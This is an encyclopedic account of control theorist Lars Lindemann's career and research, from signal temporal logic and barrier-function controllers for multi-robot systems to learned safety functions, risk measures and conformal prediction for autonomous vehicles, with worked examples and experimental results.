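# Lars Lindemann: career and research from KTH to USC and ETH Zurich

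## Studies in Kiel and Stockholm, and a doctorate on robots with timed tasks (to 2020)

Lars Lindemann is a control theorist who works on safety guarantees for robots, self-driving cars and other autonomous systems, especially those with machine-learned parts. He received his doctorate from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm in 2020, was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania until 2022, and then became an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Southern California. He is now an assistant professor at ETH Zurich, according to the *Curriculum Vitae* of his doctoral supervisor, Dimos Dimarogonas.

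Control theory studies controllers, the rules or programs that turn measurements of a system into commands to its motors or other actuators. Many of its standard aims are easy to state, such as following a path, holding a formation or staying in contact with neighbours. Lindemann's doctoral work dealt with more complex instructions, such as reaching a place between two given times while avoiding a wall, and with several robots whose tasks depend on one another.

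### Education

Lindemann took two bachelor's degrees at Christian-Albrechts-University in Kiel in 2014, one in electrical and information engineering and one in engineering management. He then took a master's degree in systems, control and robotics at KTH in 2016, according to the biography attached to his later seminar *Safe AI-Enabled Autonomy* (2022). Dimarogonas supervised his master's thesis, "Robust Model Predictive Control of Linear Systems under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications", which already dealt with the subject of his doctorate. Model predictive control means planning a short stretch ahead, carrying out the first command and then planning again. In July 2016 the two posted *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (2016), which aimed to reduce the computation such planning requires.

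He stayed at KTH for the doctorate. Jana Tumova, a specialist in planning from logical specifications, was his co-supervisor. Dimarogonas held a European Research Council grant from 2015 to 2020 for "bottom-up" planning and control of robot teams, in which each robot receives its own task and nobody checks beforehand that the tasks are compatible. Much of Lindemann's work starts from that arrangement.

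He defended the thesis, *Planning and Control of Multi-Agent Systems under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, 2020), online on 16 October 2020. Antoine Girard of the French research organisation CNRS was the opponent, the outside examiner who questions the candidate at a Swedish defence. The multi-agent systems in the title are groups of robots or vehicles whose motions or tasks depend on one another.

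### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on continuous signals over time. Its basic parts are conditions on the system's state, each given by a function h that is zero or positive exactly when the condition holds. "Eventually between a and b" requires the condition to hold at some moment in that time window, and "always between a and b" requires it to hold at every moment. "Until" requires one condition to hold until a moment in the window when a second one holds. Linear temporal logic, an older language that roboticists adopted from software verification, has similar operators but no time bounds, so it can express "visit A, then B" but not "reach B within 15 seconds".

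STL also defines a robustness value, which measures by how much a trajectory satisfies a requirement (positive) or violates it (negative). For a single condition, the robustness is h. "Eventually" takes the largest value in the window, "always" takes the smallest, "and" takes the smaller of its two parts, and "not" flips the sign.

Suppose a robot must come within 1 m of a charger at some time between 5 and 10 seconds from now, and must always stay at least 0.5 m from a wall. Its closest approach to the charger in that window is 0.7 m, which leaves a margin of 0.3. Its smallest clearance from the wall is also 0.7 m, which leaves a margin of 0.2. The robustness of the whole requirement is the smaller margin, 0.2, so the robot would still meet the requirement if a gust shifted every point of its path by less than 0.2 m in any direction. If the robot had come no closer to the charger than 1.3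 m, the robustness would have been −0.3.

A controller can therefore aim for a high number instead of just a yes. The number is awkward to work with, though, because minima and maxima have kinks and because its current value depends on where the robot will be later. To smooth the kinks, Lindemann and Dimarogonas replaced the smaller of p and q with a standard approximation, −(1/η) ln(exp(−ηp) + exp(−ηq)), where η is a positive constant that the designer picks. For margins of 0.3 and 0.2, this gives about 0.169 with η = 10 and 0.1999 with η = 50. The approximation never exceeds the true minimum, so the error is always on the cautious side.

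### Why a grid becomes too large

Most earlier controllers for temporal-logic tasks relied on a finite model of the workspace. The designer divides the workspace into cells, records which cells a robot can reach from which, combines this map with an automaton for the task, and searches the result for a path. This is often manageable with one robot, but with several, each state in the search has to record every robot's position. If the workspace has 100 cells, three robots have a million joint positions and five have ten billion, and the task automaton multiplies the count again. In *Feedback Control Strategies for Multi-Agent Systems*, Lindemann and Dimarogonas gave this computational burden as their reason for not using a grid in space or time.

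The other established option was to divide only time into discrete steps. Vasumathi Raman and colleagues had turned STL tasks into mixed-integer linear programs, optimisation problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Solving these programs takes a lot of computation even for one robot, and the resulting guarantee holds only at the sampled instants, not between them.

### Planning beforehand, feedback at run time

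The thesis divides the problem into two layers. The upper layer is a planner that breaks a complicated specification into a sequence of simpler ones. For example, "Reach A within 20 seconds, and B no more than 15 seconds after that" might become "be in A by second 12" followed by "be in B by second 25". The planner is built on timed automata, which are finite-state machines that have clocks and can change state only when the clocks show permitted values. The lower layer consists of feedback laws, which are formulas or small calculations that turn the robots' current positions into commands and provably carry out each simpler specification.

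Lindemann argued that the combination is efficient because the planning, which takes the most computation, happens offline, before the robots move. Only the quick feedback laws run during the mission. The planning layer also allows for events outside the robots' control, such as the failure of a robot or a sensor, and for imperfect knowledge of the surroundings. The search still takes a lot of computation, but slowness matters less before the mission. Planning ahead helps most when the designer can foresee what may happen.

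### Barrier functions that change with time

One family of feedback laws uses control barrier functions. A control barrier function b is a function of the system's state that is non-negative exactly where the system is allowed to be. This allowed region is usually fixed. For timed tasks, Lindemann and Dimarogonas let it move and shrink, so that b depends on time as well as the state, and a robot that stays inside the region reaches its goal on schedule.

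The controller enforces one inequality, db/dt ≥ −α(b), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the region, b can fall fairly quickly, but it can fall only slowly near the edge and not at all at the edge, so the system never leaves.

A robot on a line shows how this works. Its position is x, its command u is its velocity, so dx/dt = u, and it must get from x = 10 to below 1 by t = 5. Take b = 11 − 2t − x. At the start b = 1, so the robot is inside the region, and at t = 5 the condition b ≥ 0 amounts to x ≤ 1. With α(b) = b the inequality reads

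−2 − u ≥ −(11 − 2t − x), or u ≤ 9 − 2t − x.

At t = 0 and x = 10 this gives u ≤ −1, so the robot must move towards the goal at a speed of at least 1. If it always moves as slowly as the inequality allows, its speed rises from 1 towards 2, b shrinks as exp(−t), and at t = 5 the robot is at about x = 0.993, just inside the target.

*Decentralized Control Barrier Functions for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems under Signal Temporal Logic* (2020), by Lindemann and Dimarogonas, handles noise and unknown pushes from other robots by adding one term to the condition on each command. The designer needs to know only an upper limit C on the strength of these disturbances. In the example, the first command must then satisfy u ≤ −1 − C, so a disturbance of up to 0.5 raises the minimum speed from 1 to 1.5.

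The designer encodes the STL task in the choice of b. For an "always" task, b must lie at or below h throughout the window, and for an "eventually" task it must do so at one chosen moment in the window. The smooth minimum combines several such functions into one. The designer constructs b offline, making the robustness as large as possible. At run time, the controller computes the smallest command that satisfies the inequality by solving a convex quadratic program, which computers can do quickly and reliably.

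When several robots share a task, the inequality applies to all of them together, and the method divides the required effort among them so that each can solve its own small program. This division can make the commands jump from one value to another, and the proofs require a more general notion of a solution to a differential equation. The method also requires each robot to belong to only one task group.

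In *Barrier Function-based Collaborative Control of Multiple Robots under Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2021) later replaced schedules that change exponentially with linear ones, like the one in the example above. Linear schedules take less time to construct and are less likely to require more than the motors can deliver. The paper also includes an experiment with three omnidirectional robots, which can drive in any direction without turning first.

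### Funnel control, and a test with five robots

The other family of feedback laws needs no optimisation at run time. Funnel control keeps a quantity, here the robustness of the condition the robot must meet, between two boundaries. If the condition must always hold between 5 and 7 seconds with a target robustness of 0.25, the lower boundary starts below the robot's current robustness and rises to at least 0.25 by second 5. The upper boundary stays fixed below the highest robustness the robots could reach.

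The command is the direction in which robustness rises fastest, multiplied by a factor that depends on the position inside the funnel. The factor is zero halfway between the boundaries, about 2.2 ninety percent of the way down and about 4.6 at 99 percent, and it grows without limit towards the lower boundary. Near the upper boundary it is negative, which reverses the command's direction. The control law requires knowledge of how commands act on the robot's motion, but not of the rest of its dynamics.

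Since nobody has checked whether the tasks are compatible, two robots may work against each other and push the robustness onto a funnel boundary. Lindemann and Dimarogonas added a repair scheme for this. The affected robot first widens its funnel while keeping its robustness target positive. If that fails and time allows, the other robots postpone their own tasks to help with its task. As a last resort, it accepts a violation and lowers its target step by step to keep the violation as small as possible.

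They then tested the method on real robots with Tumova, the master's students Jakub Nowak and Lukas Schönbächler, and Meng Guo, a former student of Dimarogonas. *Coupled Multi-Robot Systems under Linear Temporal Logic and Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* describes three scenarios in a space of 7 by 7 m. The first had five robots. Two were TurtleBots, small wheeled robots that must turn before they can change direction, and they shuttled between regions under linear temporal logic. The other three, numbered 3 to 5, were omnidirectional and had two STL tasks each. A motion-capture system supplied their positions, and their controllers ran 100 times a second. The last column gives the lower bounds on robustness that the team reported.

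| Robot | Task (positions in metres) | Robustness at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Always from 21 to 30 s: within 0.1 m of (0, −2) | −0.18 |
| 4 | Always from 5 to 30 s: within 1 m of robots 3 and 5 | −1.11 |
| 5 | Always from 21 to 30 s: within 0.1 m of (0, 2) | −0.12 |
| 5 | At some time from 44 to 47 s: within 0.1 m of (−1, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 3 | At some time from 57 to 58 s: within 0.1 m of (1.5, −1.5) and 0.7 m of robot 4 | 0.02 |
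| 4 | At some time from 83 to 87 s: within 0.1 m of (2, 2) | −0.4 |

Robot 4's first task was designed to be impossible. Robots 3 and 5 had to stand at points 4 m apart, so the best robot 4 could do was wait halfway, 2 m from each, for a robustness of about −1. The bound of −1.11 is close to that, which is the experiment's best evidence that the repair scheme works. Enlisting help also worked, as robot 4 accompanied robot 3 for the task at 57 seconds before going to its own goal.

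Four of the six robustness bounds are negative. Lindemann and colleagues counted the first tasks of robots 3 and 5 as satisfied, but bounds of −0.18 and −0.12 do not establish that. The 0.5 looks like a misprint, since a tolerance of 0.1 m allows a robustness of at most 0.1. The robots avoided collisions, and the team attributed the losses in robustness mainly to doing so in a crowded space. They acknowledged that the theoretical guarantee no longer holds once motors have limits, robots must avoid one another and a digital computer issues the commands in steps.

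The method cannot handle STL tasks that specify periodic motion, so in a second scenario the team produced it indirectly, by instructing two omnidirectional robots to stay within 0.6 m of two TurtleBots that moved back and forth. The followers reproduced the periodic motion but did not stay within the required distance, with bounds of −0.45 and −0.47.

### The main limit, and a later way round it

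Neither family of feedback laws covers all of STL. The barrier method of 2020 accepts "always", "eventually" and "until", joined by "and", but it does not accept "or" or allow one timed operator inside another. The funnel method allows "get there within 5 seconds and stay for the next 10" but not "get there within 5 seconds while avoiding that region", which is an ordinary task for a robot. The law follows a gradient upward, so it needs a function with a single maximum, and an obstacle can create a local maximum where the robot gets stuck.

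The proofs also assume that commands can move the robot's state in every direction. This holds for omnidirectional robots but not for TurtleBots, so the TurtleBots in the experiment had no STL tasks. The thesis's planner partly compensates for the restriction on the language by giving the feedback laws only pieces they can execute.

*Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (Das, Choudhury and Jagtap, 2025) removed the restriction for barrier functions. Pushpak Jagtap was a postdoctoral researcher with Dimarogonas in 2020 and 2021. The method first computes a spatiotemporal tube, a ball whose centre and radius change over time, such that every trajectory inside it satisfies the full STL requirement. A computer can check only finitely many points of the tube, but a bound on how fast the robustness can change between them extends the result to the rest. The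 barrier function is then b = 1 − d²/r², where d is the robot's distance from the centre and r is the radius.

Das and colleagues' timings also show that the older funnel method is still the fastest where it applies. On a simple task, visiting two regions within 10 seconds, the funnel method took 0.14 seconds to compute, the tube method 0.42, Lindemann and Dimarogonas's barrier method 3.8, and a mixed-integer program 6.9. When the robot also had to stay 5 seconds in each region and avoid a third, the tube method took 0.50 seconds and the mixed-integer program 46, while the barrier and funnel methods could not handle the task. Das and colleagues demonstrated the tube method on one robot at a time, and left motor limits and further hardware validation to future work.

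### The book and two student awards

The fullest account of this line of work is Lindemann and Dimarogonas's 328-page textbook *Formal Methods for Multi-Agent Feedback Control Systems*, which MIT Press published on 29 April 2025. After three chapters of foundations, it covers barrier functions and then funnel control, each first with one central controller and then with control distributed among the robots. Both parts include sections on conflicting tasks. Planning with timed automata comes after the feedback laws, the reverse of the order in the thesis, and the last chapter lists open problems. One section covers unicycle models, the standard description of robots that steer like the TurtleBots. Lindemann and Dimarogonas also taught a doctoral course with the same title at TU Delft in 2023 and 2025.

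During his doctorate, Lindemann was one of five finalists for the Best Student Paper Award at the 2018 American Control Conference, and he received an Outstanding Student Paper Award at the 2019 IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, a leading meeting in the field. Under the rules in the IEEE Control Systems Society's *CDC Best Student Paper Award*, the "Outstanding Student-Paper" certificate goes to finalists who do not win the main prize, which in 2019 went to Jin-Won Kim and Prashant Mehta for a paper on nonlinear filtering. Which of Lindemann's papers earned either distinction is unconfirmed, as neither his 2022 biography nor Dimarogonas's CV names them.

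## Postdoctoral research at the University of Pennsylvania (2020 to 2022)

After his doctorate, Lindemann joined George Pappas's group at the University of Pennsylvania. The two already shared a research interest, since Pappas and Georgios Fainekos had published an early definition of robustness for temporal logic in 2006.

The barrier method in Lindemann's thesis required a model of the robot, and a person had to construct the barrier function. At Penn, he and his colleagues began to compute barrier functions from recordings of safe behaviour and to judge finished controllers by the results of many test runs. Computing the barrier functions still requires a model of the system, although later versions of the method tolerate errors in the model. Lindemann presented both lines of work in "Safe AI-Enabled Autonomy", a talk at Purdue University on 21 February 2022, as a candidate for a faculty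 post.

### Learning a barrier function from demonstrations

A safety rule such as "stay 1 m from the wall" is easy to write down but rarely works as a barrier function. A car 2 m from a wall and driving toward it at motorway speed obeys the rule but cannot brake in time. A barrier function must also exclude such states, so that from every state in the allowed region, some available command keeps the system inside it. Engineers had no general way to find such functions.

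Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, proposed to compute them from examples. Lindemann was still at KTH when he worked on this paper with Dimarogonas, the Penn researchers Alexander Robey, Haimin Hu, Hanwen Zhang and Nikolai Matni, and Stephen Tu of Google. The data are pairs of a state xᵢ and the command uᵢ that an expert gave there, where the expert may be a person or an existing controller. A computer then searches for the function h with the smallest norm, roughly the least complicated one, that satisfies three sets of inequalities:

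- h(xᵢ) ≥ γ₁ at demonstrated states, except those close to the edge of the demonstrated region
- h(xᵢ) ≤ −γ₂ at points in a thin layer around that region
- ∇h(xᵢ)·f(xᵢ, uᵢ) + α(h(xᵢ)) ≥ γ₃ at every demonstrated state

The three γs are positive safety margins, and the model f(x, u) gives the rate at which the state changes. The third line is the barrier condition from the doctoral work, with the expert's command filled in. The points for the second line need no commands and a computer can generate them, so obtaining them doesn't require any crashes.

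If h is a weighted sum of fixed functions and α is linear, the search is a convex problem that standard software solves reliably. If h is a neural network, the problem is not convex, and Robey and colleagues replaced the inequalities with penalties for violating them. Someone therefore has to check after training whether the network satisfies the inequalities.

### Why samples can vouch for the states between them

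The inequalities cover only the sampled states, and a real system spends nearly all its time between them. The proof closes the gap with a limit on how fast things can change. Let q(x) be the left side of the third inequality, and let L be the most that q can change per unit of distance. If every state in the region lies within ε of some sample xᵢ, then

q(x) ≥ q(xᵢ) − L‖x − xᵢ‖ ≥ γ₃ − Lε,

which is at least zero whenever ε ≤ γ₃/L. The expert's command at the nearest sample therefore also works at x. The same argument extends the first two inequalities.

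In a two-dimensional test, Robey and colleagues used γ₃ = 0.01 and ε = 0.0167, so q could change by at most 0.6 per unit of distance. They confirmed that all the conditions held. If the samples had been three times as far apart, with L = 0.6, the lower bound would have been 0.01 − 0.03 = −0.02, and the proof would have failed.

A failed proof does not mean the system will crash. Where demonstrations are sparse, h may classify a state as safe even though no command can keep the system inside the region from there. The kind of demonstration matters as well as the number. A driver who never drifts from the middle of the lane provides no data on how to steer back from its edge, and Robey and colleagues advised that experts show how to move away from danger.

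Dense data also require many samples. The number grows roughly as (r/ε)ᵈ, where r is the width of the region and d is the number of quantities that describe the state. If r is ten times ε, two dimensions need about a hundred samples and six need about a million. Demonstrations reduce the number needed somewhat, since they concentrate on the states that matter.

The paper's other tests simulated two aircraft, whose positions and headings gave the system six dimensions. One barrier function was learned from runs of an existing controller started from 400 random states, and another from people steering the aircraft in a browser game. Both kept the aircraft apart in every trial, all of which started from positions where the ordinary controller would have caused a collision. These results are encouraging, but simulations are much weaker evidence than the proof.

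### The walking robot

A walking robot's leg speeds change abruptly when a foot lands. In *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data*, Lindemann, Hu and colleagues (2020) added a condition for such jumps, requiring h to be non-negative immediately after each one.

They first tried this on a simulated bouncing ball with a speed limit, using 5,000 safe states and 4,560 points labelled unsafe. The ball stayed within the limit throughout the run. When they checked the conditions of their theorem afterwards, each held at between 95 and 100 percent of the data points. The theorem requires every condition to hold at all of the points, so strictly speaking it did not apply.

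The walker was a simulated two-legged machine that walks down a slope, with motors at the hip and at the ankle of the standing leg. Its state consists of the angle and angular speed of each leg. The expert was an existing controller that regulates the walker's energy. Lindemann and colleagues added the learned barrier function to a walker whose motors were otherwise off and counted a run as a success if it lasted at least eight steps. The walker succeeded from roughly the same starting states as the expert, and also from some where the expert failed. However, they varied only the swinging leg's starting state, so the test covers a small part of the possible states.

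Both 2020 papers assumed an exact model. *Learning Robust Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Uncertain Systems* (Robey, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021) dropped that assumption by subtracting the worst-case effect of a model error of known size from the barrier condition. Robey and colleagues trained the walker with disturbances of up to 0.25 and tested it with disturbances from 0 to 0.4. The new controller was more robust to them than the 2020 version, which was itself much more robust than the expert. They credited the 2020 version's performance to its safety margins.

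### The self-driving car

The second case study from the talk was lane keeping in CARLA, a driving simulator. In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) allowed for errors in both the sensors and the model. The learned function controlled only the steering, while the simulator's own controller handled the speed. The model describes the car by its distance and angle from the planned path rather than its position on the map, so the same function can be used on other roads.

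In tests that used the car's exact state, the team compared the learned controller with the expert from many starting positions on both the training course and a new one. One run on the new course ended in a collision.

They then replaced the exact distance from the path with an estimate that an 18-layer neural network made from dashboard-camera images. The car still received its exact speed and angle to the path. The learned controller fell further behind the expert, which is unsurprising because the expert still used the exact state.

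The weakest part of the argument is the error bound. The team set the camera's maximum error to 0.1, and the guarantee holds only if the network's error never exceeds that, even on images unlike those it was trained on. The team plotted the network's accuracy on the training images, which is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones. Lindemann and colleagues also acknowledged that satisfying all the theorem's conditions may be impossible in practice.

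Researchers still use the 2020 paper as a reference point for learned barrier functions, as in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) and *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026).

### Measuring the risk of failure

The second half of the talk starts with a finished controller, possibly a neural network too complicated to analyse directly. Lindemann argued that such networks are fragile and that their use had led to systems "taking excessive risk". He proposed running the system many times, computing the robustness of each run with respect to an STL requirement, and applying a risk measure to the results. Risk measures come from finance and summarise the bad tail of a distribution in one number.

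Two imaginary controllers, with ten runs each, show why the average is not enough.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.5 in all ten runs | 0.6 in nine runs, −0.4 in one |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Level that nine runs in ten reach | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average of the worst tenth | 0.5 | −0.4 |

A and B have the same average, but only B ever violates the requirement. The comparison also depends on the risk measure. The third row corresponds to value-at-risk, which doesn't account for how bad the remaining runs are and even ranks B above A. The last row corresponds to conditional value-at-risk, which reflects B's failure.

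Ten runs are also too few, because a controller that fails one time in ten has a 35 percent chance of completing all ten without a failure. Even after 100 runs without a failure, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent. A risk estimate from data therefore needs a margin of error. It also applies only to conditions like those of the test runs.

Lindemann had worked on risk before he came to Penn. In *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), he and his co-authors put the risk measure inside the STL formula, computing the risk of violating each basic condition and combining the results step by step. The Penn work measures the risk of whole runs instead, which can give a very different result. If a robot has a 1 percent chance of a collision at each of ten moments, and the collisions occur in different runs, then 10 percent of runs fail, although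 the risk at each moment is only 1 percent. Lindemann developed the whole-run approach with Matni and Pappas in 2021, and Lejun Jiang joined them for the longer *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022).

In the talk, Lindemann also compared four neural-network controllers for a self-driving car by their risk, but his abstract does not indicate which did best. In 2022, he published a journal article with Matthew Cleaveland, Radoslav Ivanov and Pappas on the risk of neural-network controllers.

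In *Risk-Bounded Temporal Logic Control of Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems*, Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) made risk a design requirement, developing controllers that keep the risk of a violation below a set limit. They translated each risk condition into an ordinary condition on the mean and covariance of the state, then used timed automata, as in Lindemann's thesis, to find a sequence of conditions for the system to follow. The method applies to linear systems, a much narrower class than the systems with neural-network controllers in the talk.

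### Robustness to bad timing

The usual robustness value accounts for shifts in space but not for delays. Lindemann studied robustness to timing errors with Alena Rodionova, Pappas and, in several papers, Manfred Morari.

Suppose a robot must be at a charger from second 5 to second 10, and it plans to arrive at second 3 and leave at second 14. It can run up to 2 seconds late or 4 seconds early and still meet the requirement. If either can happen, its margin is the smaller of these, 2 seconds. A plan to arrive at second 4.9 would have the same robustness in space if the robot stopped at the same spot, but a delay of 0.2 seconds would make it miss the requirement.

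*Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) made this margin a goal of control design, and *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) dealt with forward and backward shifts together. The problem is harder for teams of robots, because two robots that are both 3 seconds late for a meeting still meet, but they may miss each other if only one is late. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals*, which Lindemann wrote with Rodionova and Pappas in 2022, extended temporal robustness to signals that vary randomly from run to run.

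### Awards in 2021 and 2022

Lindemann shared in the Student Best Paper Award at the 2021 IEEE Conference on Decision and Control. His 2022 biography lists him as a co-author, while the biography for his talk *Safe Control for Learning-Enabled Autonomy with Conformal Prediction* lists him as an advisor (Lindemann, 2024). Neither identifies the paper. The online bibliography *Lars Lindemann* lists three of his papers at that conference: the one on time-robust control, the first Penn paper on STL risk, and one on motion planning with uncertain estimates. The risk paper is unlikely to have won a student prize, since Lindemann, by then a postdoc, wrote it with two professors. The time-robust control paper, with Rodionova as first author, is a plausible candidate, but this is unconfirmed.

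According to the 2024 biography, he was also a best-paper finalist in 2022 at another conference, Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control. The paper was probably "Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals", his only paper from that conference in the bibliography.

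## The University of Southern California: safety guarantees from conformal prediction

Lindemann joined the University of Southern California (USC) as an assistant professor of computer science in January 2023, the starting date given in Dawson's *Eleven New Faculty Join USC's Department of Computer Science* (2022). He stayed until 2025, according to the biography in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). This survey is also the broadest account of his research in this period. At USC he led the Safe Autonomy and Intelligent Distributed Systems (SAIDS) lab, held a courtesy post in electrical engineering and was associate director of the Center for Autonomy and AI.

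He worked closely there with Jyotirmoy Deshmukh, a former Toyota research engineer and Penn postdoc who co-directed the center. The center opened in 2021 and works with Toyota and Siemens, according to USC Viterbi's *Unlocking the Road Ahead* (2024). Both companies helped fund the survey, whose co-authors included two USC doctoral students, Yiqi Zhao and Xinyi Yu.

The learned barrier functions from Penn needed a limit on the error of the car's camera network, and the team had to assume one. Conformal prediction computes such a limit from data, but the limit holds only with a chosen probability.

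### From past errors to an error bound

Suppose a neural network predicts where a pedestrian will be one second from now. Engineers take K recorded walks that they did not use for training, run the network on each, and measure how far each prediction was from the pedestrian's actual position. These recordings are the calibration data. The engineers sort the K errors from smallest to largest and choose an allowed failure rate d. The bound C is the error with rank

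⌈(K + 1)(1 − d)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For K = 99 and d = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so C is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 m, the next pedestrian will be within 0.8 m of the predicted position with a probability of at least 95 percent.

The proof is a counting argument. If the 99 old errors and the new one are independent and come from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking. It is no larger than C if it takes one of the lowest 95 places, which happens with probability 95%. The proof holds for any network and any distribution, but the bound is large if the network is poor.

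When the rank exceeds K, no such error exists and the bound is infinite. A finite bound requires K ≥ (1 − d)/d, so stricter safety targets need more data. A failure rate of 5 percent takes at least 19 recordings, while one in 10,000 takes at least 9,999.

The same method can test a finished controller. Each run's score is the negative of its robustness, and the method gives a level of robustness that a new run will reach with the chosen probability. This is close to the value-at-risk estimates from Penn, with a correction for the limited number of runs. In the survey, Lindemann and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The requirement limited the pole's angle to 0.2 and the cart's distance from the centre to 4.5. With 500 calibration runs, the lower bound on robustness averaged 0.113, so the network met the requirement with a probability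 of at least 95 percent.

### Bounding a whole trajectory

A robot that plans ahead needs error bounds for many future time steps. The simplest way to get them is to bound each step separately and divide the allowed failure rate among the steps. With 20 steps and a total allowed failure rate of 5 percent, each step gets 0.25 percent. This takes at least 0.9975/0.0025 = 399 calibration trajectories, and with exactly 399, the bound at each step is the largest error observed at that step in the calibration data.

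The result is also too cautious. A pedestrian who turns unexpectedly at step 8 is likely to be far from the predictions at steps 9 and 10 as well, so adding up the failure rates counts the same failure several times.

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, a paper that Lindemann and Pappas co-wrote, gave each trajectory a single score instead:

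R = max(α₁R₁, α₂R₂, …, α₂₀R₂₀),

where Rₜ is the error at step t and the αs are positive weights. One application of conformal prediction to R gives a bound C, and with probability 1 − d every error Rₜ is then at most C/αₜ. The minimum number of calibration trajectories falls from 399 to 19.

The weights matter because errors usually grow with time. If the typical error is 0.1 m at the first step and 2 m at the last, equal weights would put a circle with a radius of about 2 m around every prediction. Cleaveland and colleagues kept the sum of the weights fixed and chose the weights that make C as small as possible. This needs extra trajectories, because tuning the weights on the calibration data would undermine the ranking argument. A quicker option in the survey is to divide each step's error by the largest error at that step in the extra data.

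In the survey, Lindemann and colleagues compared the methods on simulated pedestrians over 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds. They used 596 calibration trajectories and another 50 for the weights, and repeated the experiment 500 times with a target of 95 percent.

| Method | Trajectories within the bounds at all 20 steps | Time to compute the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bound for each step | 99.4% | none |
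| One score, quick weights | 94.6% | 0.00016 s |
| One score, optimised weights | 94.6% | 0.083 s |

The single score came very close to the target, and the optimised weights gave the smallest regions. Separate bounds covered almost every trajectory but leave a robot less room to move.

### Planning around pedestrians

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) presents the planning method, which predates the single score and uses separate bounds. A neural network predicts the pedestrians' next positions, and a model predictive controller looks for the best route that stays at least the required distance plus C from each predicted position. If the required distance is 0.5 m and C is 0.8 m, the route must stay at least 1.3 m from each predicted position. A pedestrian who is within 0.8 m of the prediction is then at least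 0.5 m from the robot.

The robot replans at every step with new predictions, because the bounds for distant moments are large and may leave no route at all if it plans the whole route at the start. It executes only the first command of each plan, so the guarantee depends only on the bounds for one step ahead. The guarantee also requires every replanning problem to have a solution. The proof assumes this, and the survey lists it among the open problems.

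The first test used three simulated pedestrians, with 2,000 trajectories for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. The allowed failure rate was 5 percent over 20 steps. The pedestrians stayed within the bounds throughout in 498 of the 500 test trajectories, more than the 475 required. Replanning reduced the average value of the route's objective function, which penalised high speeds, from 414 to 367.

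For the second test, Lindemann and colleagues simulated a car at an intersection with four pedestrians in CARLA, the driving simulator used in the Penn work. They used 1,000 trajectories for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. The car drove for 30 seconds, replanning twice a second with a five-second horizon. It violated the safety distance in one of the 100 runs.

That is a good result but not a clean test of the theorem. The team calculated the bounds for 30 steps, although the drive had 60, because data were scarce. (The 1,500 trajectories would have been just enough for 60 steps, with each bound equal to the largest recorded error.) They also found that the bounds for a given number of steps ahead were similar throughout the drive, and used the smallest of them. Because their model of the car did not quite match the simulator's, they let the controller break the distance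 constraint, with a penalty, when it had no other solution. One violation in 100 runs is also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 5 percent.

The survey extends the planning method from keeping a distance to full STL tasks that involve other agents, such as returning regularly to a moving vehicle.

### Checking requirements during operation

A controller that meets its requirement in 99 percent of runs still fails in the rest, and early warning of a failure would help. Runtime verification checks, while a system runs, whether it meets or will meet its requirement. Ordinary monitors often can't give an answer until late in the run, because the run so far is compatible with both success and failure. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022), Lindemann, Xin Qin, Deshmukh and Pappas used a neural network to predict the rest of the run and conformal prediction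 to account for the network's errors. Qin and Deshmukh were at USC.

Their direct method computes the robustness of the predicted run. For each calibration run, the score is the predicted robustness minus the actual robustness, so a positive score means the prediction was too optimistic. Suppose an aircraft must stay above a certain altitude, the bound C on the score is 40 m, and the network predicts a margin of 120 m. The actual margin is then at least 80 m with 95 percent probability. If the predicted margin were only 30 m, the lower bound would be −10 m, which is too low to guarantee that the aircraft stays above the required altitude.

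The indirect method first puts bounds around the predicted states, as in the planning paper. It then computes the worst value each basic condition could take within those bounds and combines these values by the usual rules for robustness. The result is more cautious, but it shows which condition is at risk and when, which helps when changing the plan. Neither method requires retraining the network when the requirement changes.

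The first case study was a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft performing a manoeuvre to avoid the ground. It had to stay above 750 m for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds. The team used 1,520 trajectories for training, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing. Whenever either method predicted that the aircraft would meet the requirement, it did. A monitor that never predicted success would also pass that check, so how often the bound held is the better measure. The direct bound held in 96 of the 100 test runs.

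The second case study tested two lane-keeping controllers on a long left turn in CARLA. One imitated an expert, and the other used a barrier function learned from demonstrations. The car had to stay within 2.25 of the lane's centre after the first ten seconds. After any deviation of 1.25 or more, it also had to return to smaller deviations within five seconds and keep to them for five seconds. Each controller had 700 training, 200 calibration and 100 test trajectories. The team tested only the direct method, because the indirect one needs a separate bound for each time step. At a failure rate of 5 percent, 200 calibration trajectories would support such bounds for only ten steps.

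| Test | Runs in which the direct bound held (target: 95 of 100) |
|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 96 |
| Imitating controller, first requirement | 95 |
| Barrier-function controller, first requirement | 95 |
| Imitating controller, second requirement | 98 |
| Barrier-function controller, second requirement | 92 |

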